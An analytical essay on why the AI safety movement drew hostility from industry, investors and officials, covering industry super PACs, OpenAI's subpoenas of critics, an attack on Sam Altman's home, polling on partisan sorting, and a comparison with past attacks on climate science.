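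The book has had some success with politicians. It reportedly persuaded Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, to take the danger seriously. In February 2026 its authors met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in Berkeley. Both men are on the left and already distrusted billionaires and big technology companies, so a warning that such companies might kill everyone fitted their beliefs. Nobody seems to have reported a similar convert among the officials around Trump.

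Jacob Coxon's resignation post reached far more people than the book, but its reach does not show how many people it persuaded. The share of Americans who thought AI was developing too fast was almost the same in late September 2026 as in February, so the post and the argument that followed had no visible effect on that opinion. They may have changed how much people care about the issue, which the polls did not track.

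Warnings may have had a clearer effect on awareness in 2023. Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on the subject, asks people to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century and counts how many mention AI unprompted. One of its members wrote in a comment to Johanna that the share rose from 7% early that year to 12% by the middle. The pause letter and the extinction statement both appeared in those months, but so did a lot of news about ChatGPT.

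### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his bag listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk from AI and reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years on the public chat server of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. These allegations date from the weeks after the arrest.

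PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Others in AI safety also quickly condemned the attack. Many of the jokes and offers of support came from social media users outside the movement, who seemed more angry at rich executives than afraid of superintelligence.

In an earlier, milder case, clips surfaced of John Sherman, a former television producer, a little over two weeks after the Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement. In them, he told podcast listeners that the right response to the AI race was to go to the laboratories and "burn them down". The center parted ways with him. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the technology down.

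Transformer argues that telling people everyone will die need not encourage violence, because climate activists have spoken of existential stakes for decades without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives, and because organised politics gives angry people something else to do. The climate comparison is only partly reassuring, since few climate campaigners claim that a handful of named companies will probably kill everybody within a few years. A person who believes that has a stronger motive for violence than someone who fears warming over the coming century.

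Research on other movements suggests that radicals can increase support for moderates. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) describes two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Participants supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence. Radical aims alone did not have this effect. The moderate group was identical in every version, but participants found it more reasonable and identified with it more when it appeared beside a group that used radical tactics.

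By contrast, an earlier paper, *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), found in six experiments that people gave less support to movements that blocked roads or vandalised property. In five of the six, they also gave less support to the cause. The findings are compatible if radicals hurt themselves and their cause but make a clearly separate group look better by comparison.

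AI safety is badly placed to benefit from that contrast. Hardly anyone outside the movement can tell PauseAI from the Center for AI Safety, and Ngo's argument about Baptists and Episcopalians suggests that hostile outsiders would not care about the difference anyway. Quick condemnations at least make the difference easier to see. The participants were also ordinary people reading short descriptions. An executive who has seen a list of his colleagues' home addresses is unlikely to react as they did.

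### Blunt warnings and hostile officials

Trump called the fear of AI a hoax six days after Coxon resigned, but the bluntness of Coxon's post may not be what angered the government. Dario Amodei's much milder essay came out between the two events, and the officials and the memo that followed concentrated on Amodei at least as much as on Coxon. In 2024 investors had fought SB 1047 just as hard, though the bill was written in ordinary legal language. A demand for restraint seems to provoke these critics whatever its tone.

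Discretion did not protect the movement either. For years it avoided the public and worked through grants, fellowships and private meetings, and in 2023 journalists attacked it for doing so. Much of the evidence that critics later used to accuse it of secrecy came from this strategy.

How advocates come across still matters in smaller ways. Officials who found Amodei weird advised against letting him meet the president, so seeming strange can keep someone out of a meeting even when it doesn't decide the policy. Some officials, including Susie Wiles and Scott Bessent, wanted more oversight, and careless wording could still have alienated them. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which Trippenbach and colleagues found did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents, might appeal to them more than talk of machines with their own goals.

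Blunt warnings probably sway some of the public and annoy some officials, but both effects look smaller than the movement's admirers and critics suppose. The value of bluntness depends on what a campaigner wants. In Johanna's experiment, a hopeful article raised support for regulation about as much as a frightening one, so a campaigner who wants audits or a licensing law can sound hopeful without losing much support. A campaigner who wants development to stop has a harder choice, because the frightening article raised support for a pause the most.

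## Would the hostility have come anyway?

A rival explanation is that companies and investors attack the AI safety movement because the rules it proposes would cost them money, and politicians attack it because doing so helps their side. On this view, the attackers cite Sam Bankman-Fried and the congressional fellows, but would have found other grounds for criticism without them. Advocates who asked for laws met much the same opposition whether they were blunt or discreet, as one would expect if their opponents cared mainly about the laws.

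### An election fund for the industry

The best evidence of a commercial motive is Leading the Future, a network of political committees. Its main committee is a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, also donated.

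The network said it had raised $125 million in 2025, and its total later passed $140 million. These sums are hard to check. The larger one includes money donors had only promised, and the main committee's official filing showed $50.3 million raised directly.

The super PAC's stated aim was to back candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda", according to its launch announcement, quoted in Piper (2026), *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports that it favours politicians of either party who want one national set of rules and oppose a patchwork of state laws. A company can want that for respectable reasons, since fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow. But Congress had not passed a national law, so overriding state laws before it did would have removed most of the existing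 rules.

The network also includes a nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter essay hostile to the industry, describes how a marketing agency working from the nonprofit's brief offered influencers $5,000 per video to talk about AI and competition with China. Viewers would not have known who was paying. Critics of the safety movement had complained about hidden funding for years, and some of the industry's donors were now paying for a campaign whose funding was at least as well hidden.

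### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future copied its methods from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent more than $40 million in 2024 to defeat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* explains the strategy as making an example of one politician to deter others from crossing the industry. For AI, that politician was Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly. He was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, a transparency law for AI developers, and announced in late 2025 that he was running for Congress.

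In its adverts, the network accused Bores of "enabling ICE and powering their deportations" because he had once worked at Palantir, a contractor to the immigration agency. Bores said the claims were false. A co-founder of Palantir was helping to pay for the adverts. The district was safely Democratic, and its voters were likely to care more about deportations than about whether AI companies should publish safety plans.

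Bores lost the primary on 23 June 2026 with about 35% of the vote to Micah Lasher's 39%. It is hard to say how much the adverts mattered. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, but super PACs that favour AI regulation spent over $19 million for him. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor, and at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. On the betting site Kalshi, Bores's chance of winning rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% on the day before the vote. Lasher's rose too, from 61% to 68%, so both men's gains came from weaker candidates.

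It is not clear that the campaign got the industry a friendlier congressman. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies that had taken an interest in the seat, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you". The campaign may have worked better as a threat to other legislators. John O'Farrell, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, summed up its message to them as "Touch A.I. regulation, and we will come for you, too" in The New York Times' *I was a V.C. Partner. We Can’t Let Silicon Valley Buy Democracy*.

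The race fits the rival explanation well. Bores had sponsored a public law, and his opponents' main accusation had nothing to do with effective altruism or existential risk. But they also criticised the money he got from the safety side's super PACs, so part of their attack was about the movement's own conduct.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI also used a lawsuit to put pressure on critics. In August 2025, while defending itself against Elon Musk's suit over its conversion from a charity into a business, it demanded documents from organisations that had criticised the conversion. Particle News' *OpenAI’s subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit* counts at least seven. Six had no part in the lawsuit, and the seventh had only filed a supporting brief. OpenAI asked who their donors were and requested any communication that mentioned Musk, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg.

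One target was Encode, an AI safety charity that had worked on California's SB 53. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, was sitting down to dinner with his wife when a sheriff's deputy arrived with a subpoena. He wrote that the company had also asked for all his private communications about SB 53 (reproduced by thezvi in *OpenAI #15*). Another target was Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). Johnston complained that insurers then refused to cover his charity because of the news reports (*OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*).

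*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the subpoenas routine. The company suspected that Musk had organised or funded its newest critics. A defendant may reasonably ask whether the rival suing it also pays its critics. It is harder to see why OpenAI needed a charity lawyer's messages about a state bill, and some of its own employees publicly questioned the tactic.

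The groups denied taking Musk's money, and OpenAI does not seem to have published any evidence that they did. No court seems to have ruled on whether the subpoenas were proper. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the lawsuit ended in May 2026, when the jury found that Musk had sued too late.

OpenAI's subpoena targets included a charity with one employee, which is too small to be a threatening concentration of power, and the San Francisco Foundation, which is a local grantmaker rather than an AI safety group. The targets had all opposed a conversion worth billions of dollars to OpenAI and its investors.

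### Money on the safety side, and the November results

Some of the industry's money supports regulation. Public First, led by the former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, backs candidates who want stricter oversight. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that its main arm, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic had specified that $20 million could not be used to influence federal elections. At least $5.5 million that Public First Action passed to super PACs came from donors it did not name, so the safety side also has a transparency problem.

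The table shows how the two networks did in November, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light national regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |

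Leading the Future's higher success rate owes a lot to its choice of safe seats, and it lost several of the riskier races it entered. Committees linked to the AI industry spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points (UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*). Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. Sherrod Brown, whom the cryptocurrency industry had made an example of, returned to the Senate after campaigning on voters' unease about data centres.

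Some of the candidates Leading the Future backed may also disappoint it. Ben McAdams of Utah, among its biggest beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". It spent over $2 million on adverts supporting Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida, and he ended up favouring state regulation. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's employees objected to the campaign against Bores, and the investor Ron Conway said he would not give again.

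The money may still have been useful. A federal law must pass both chambers and usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so opponents have many chances to stop it. An industry that wants to block legislation can therefore succeed even if it is unpopular and loses elections.

The safety side's spending has made some of its own supporters uneasy. In *The flood*, Leicht worries that politicians who care about safety but disagree with the movement on other points will expect "a stern talking to and an ad to go with it". A reader of Transformer thought Bores would have been more believable without millions from Anthropic. That reader was not defending an investment or a party, so commercial interest cannot explain all the distrust.

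### Mike Levine's argument

abrahamrowe (2026), in *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, described feeling unsettled by "immense, undemocratic political spending" on behalf of AI safety, and added that its enemies were spending more too. In the comments Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested that those enemies probably existed because of the movement's earlier attempts to gain power. Levine, who had answered journalists for Open Philanthropy in 2023, disagreed.

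His evidence was the Palantir adverts. He argued that people who would use Lonsdale's money to attack someone for working at Palantir will say anything that might help them win. In his view, they don't choose their targets for bad behaviour, and they would attack even effective altruists who sought no influence at all. Levine also objected to the idea that the movement had started the conflict. Anyone who says so, he argued, is treating an unregulated industry as the natural state of things and any attempt to oversee it as aggression.

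Shah had already called the attackers bad-faith actors, so he had little trouble with the Palantir example. He pointed out that even a dishonest attacker has to pick somebody, and asked three questions:

- Why do they attack effective altruists and not AI ethics scholars?
- Why was SB 1047 so controversial when much more burdensome AI bills, especially for small companies, got hardly any attention?
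- If the attackers only want to win, why pick a fight with a movement that can raise money to fight back?

Levine's side can partly answer the question about ethics scholars, because Trump's administration also went after the scholars' agenda in its instructions to the government's standards agency. SB 1047 is harder for them to explain. If hostility follows the cost of a rule, a bill that spared ordinary start-ups should not have upset start-up investors more than bills that would have hit those start-ups directly. Perhaps some investors believed the false claims about prison sentences. The obvious reason to pick a fight with a well-funded movement is that it might get its laws passed, but giving that answer means accepting most of Shah's argument that influence attracts attack.

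Levine accepts some of it too, since he thinks that seeking power "activated" opposition that was "always latently there". This implies that a less ambitious movement would have faced less hostility for a few years. He and Shah still disagree about whether a movement could win the same laws in some other way and provoke less hatred, which Shah's view allows and Levine's mostly doesn't.

Transformer's April essay on the movement's strategy suggests a third possibility. It argues that the movement worked behind the scenes for so long that it left a vacuum, which industry lobbyists helped to fill. If so, the movement did not create its opponents, but it gave them an easier start than they would have had against an organised public.

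Local campaigns against data centres would make a good comparison, though nobody seems to have made it. They threaten many of the same companies, and 43 cities voted in November to restrict such projects, but the campaigners usually complain about electricity bills and land. If investors and officials described these campaigners as harshly as they describe effective altruists, that would support Levine's view. Milder treatment would suggest that the safety movement's donors, Washington fellowships and strange ideas add to the hostility.

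### Do the parties take sides on everything?

The reader who scored Richard Ngo's *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* at zero made a political version of the argument. Americans' party loyalties now line up with where they live, how they worship and who their friends are, which political scientists call social sorting. This leaves few voters with ties to both sides who might keep an issue from becoming partisan. Once voters give an issue a lot of weight, one party takes a position and the other has a reason to take the opposite one. The reader thought only a different electoral system could change this, such as proportional representation or score voting, in which voters rate every candidate.

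If this is right, the movement needs public attention to get a law through Congress, but that attention turns half of Congress against the law. Good manners would not remove this trade-off, and Ngo's advice about legitimacy would make little difference.

The theory predicts a small gap between the parties while AI is obscure and a wider one as voters start to care about it. In 2025, nearly equal shares of Republicans and Democrats, about half of each, told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms* (2026). By late September 2026, the parties were 22 points apart in the AP-NORC poll on whether AI was developing too quickly.

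The questions are different, so the apparent partisan sorting may not be real. A Republican can be as worried about AI as a Democrat and still want it to develop fast, because the president says the country has to beat China. Only the same question, asked repeatedly before and after September 2026, would show whether the gap widened. Most Republicans in the AP-NORC poll still thought AI was moving too fast, so the parties' voters differed in how many were worried but were not on opposite sides.

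AI had certainly become a more salient issue. The pollster David Shor, whom thezvi quotes, found that its salience rose as much in one week that autumn as in the whole previous year, but it still ranked 22nd of 39 issues, roughly level with crime. In an exit poll cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. People tend to call almost any issue important when a pollster asks about it by name, so Shor's ranking is probably the better guide. If he is right, most of the sorting may not have happened yet.

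Donors and candidates have divided along party lines more than voters have. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million and the Brockmans $50 million, in both cases mostly to Republicans. Democrats ran against the AI industry and won. Senator Ed Markey promised so many subpoenas that technology executives would "need to plant new forests". This division also helps explain the White House memo of September 2026. Its remarks about abortion and veganism show Republican readers which party effective altruists belong to, though they have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

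Several prominent conservatives break the pattern. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Josh Hawley, a very conservative senator from Missouri, questioned witnesses at the Senate hearing on rogue AI in the autumn of 2026. Shor also found large majorities in both parties for immediate government action, even among people he had first reminded of the risk from China. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. Every issue has a few mavericks, but a vote of 99 to 1 is harder to reconcile with the theory. The senators were voting on who may regulate AI, though, and a Republican can defend his state's powers without sharing the movement's fears.

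### What happened just before each attack?

The timing of the attacks is another test. If the movement's conduct causes the hostility, attacks should follow revelations about that conduct, whereas if money and politics cause it, attacks should come when somebody has a real chance of restraining AI companies. The table leaves out the fight over SB 1047 because opposition to a bill always comes after the bill.

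| Hostility | What had just happened |
|---|---|
| March 2023: AI ethics scholars | An open letter asked for a six-month pause |
| October 2023: journalists | Politico reported who was paying for fellows in Congress |
| November 2023: investors | OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman |
| August 2025: Leading the Future, OpenAI's subpoenas | The Senate had protected state AI laws, and California was considering SB 53 |
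| October 2025: White House advisers | California had enacted SB 53 |
| November 2025: Leading the Future's campaign against Bores | The sponsor of New York's AI law was running for Congress |
| September 2026: Trump's officials | Jacob Coxon resigned, and Dario Amodei asked for a slower pace |

Five of the seven followed an attempt at restraint, and one followed a revelation. The other followed Altman's dismissal, which was both an attempt at restraint and a revelation, because directors with ties to effective altruism used their power abruptly and put a great deal of other people's money at risk. Semafor reported within four days of the dismissal that the AI industry had turned against effective altruism.

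The White House advisers in October 2025 were David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan. Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called safety advocates out of touch. In *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, guessed that Sacks was worried because the movement was growing. Steinhauser was not a neutral observer, but the timing is consistent with his guess.

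The count is weaker evidence than it looks. Since 2023 somebody has been proposing to restrain AI companies most of the time. Suppose a serious proposal was under discussion in two-thirds of all months. Leaving out the ambiguous case, the probability that at least five of six attacks would follow one by pure chance is

6 × (2/3)⁵ × (1/3) + (2/3)⁶ ≈ 0.35

or about one in three. The choice of episodes also matters, and someone who thinks the movement brought its troubles on itself could draw up a different list.

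The age of the accusations is more informative. Both the FTX fraud and the talk used against Jason Matheny of RAND were years old when critics brought them up. That such old material suddenly became useful suggests that something else had changed.

Ngo could accept all of this, because asking for a law is also a way of seeking influence. An attack that follows a bill therefore fits his theory as well as Levine's. The dates are evidence against the idea that scandals drive the hostility of officials and investors, but they don't show whether those critics resent losing money or resent the movement's growing power over them.

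### Climate scientists had the same experience

A field can draw organised hostility without billionaire patrons or odd moral theories, as climate science did. Around 1990, as governments started to negotiate limits on emissions, oil and coal companies began to fund campaigns against them. Opponents soon attacked individual scientists too. After the physicist Ben Santer helped to write a 1995 United Nations report that found a human influence on the climate, industry lobbyists accused him of doctoring it. In 2010 Virginia's attorney general demanded documents about the climatologist Michael Mann from his former university, and two years later the state's supreme court rejected the demand.

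The timing of the attacks on climate scientists is familiar too. In November 2009, a few weeks before the Copenhagen summit on emissions, someone published thousands of stolen emails between climate scientists. Some of the emails were embarrassing, and critics exploited them, but several inquiries found no fraud. American voters also split by party over climate change. In the late 1990s, Gallup found that nearly half of Republicans and a similar share of Democrats thought global warming had already begun. Ten years later, the gap between the parties was more than 30 points.

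The comparison with climate science has limits. Climate scientists could point to measured warming, while AI safety researchers mostly forecast events that have never happened, so someone can doubt AI risk without a financial motive. The AI industry is also more divided than the oil industry was. Few oil companies campaigned for strict limits on emissions, but Anthropic funds one side of the fight over AI, and the heads of its main competitors have publicly agreed that AI could be very dangerous.

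Some threatened industries eventually stop fighting. Manufacturers of CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, attacked the science in the 1970s. By the late 1980s the largest of them, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes and supported an international phase-out. Ronald Reagan signed the treaty, and the Senate approved it with no votes against. The public knew the danger well, but the parties did not split over it, probably because nobody powerful still had much to lose. AI developers, by contrast, have no substitute to sell in place of more capable AI.
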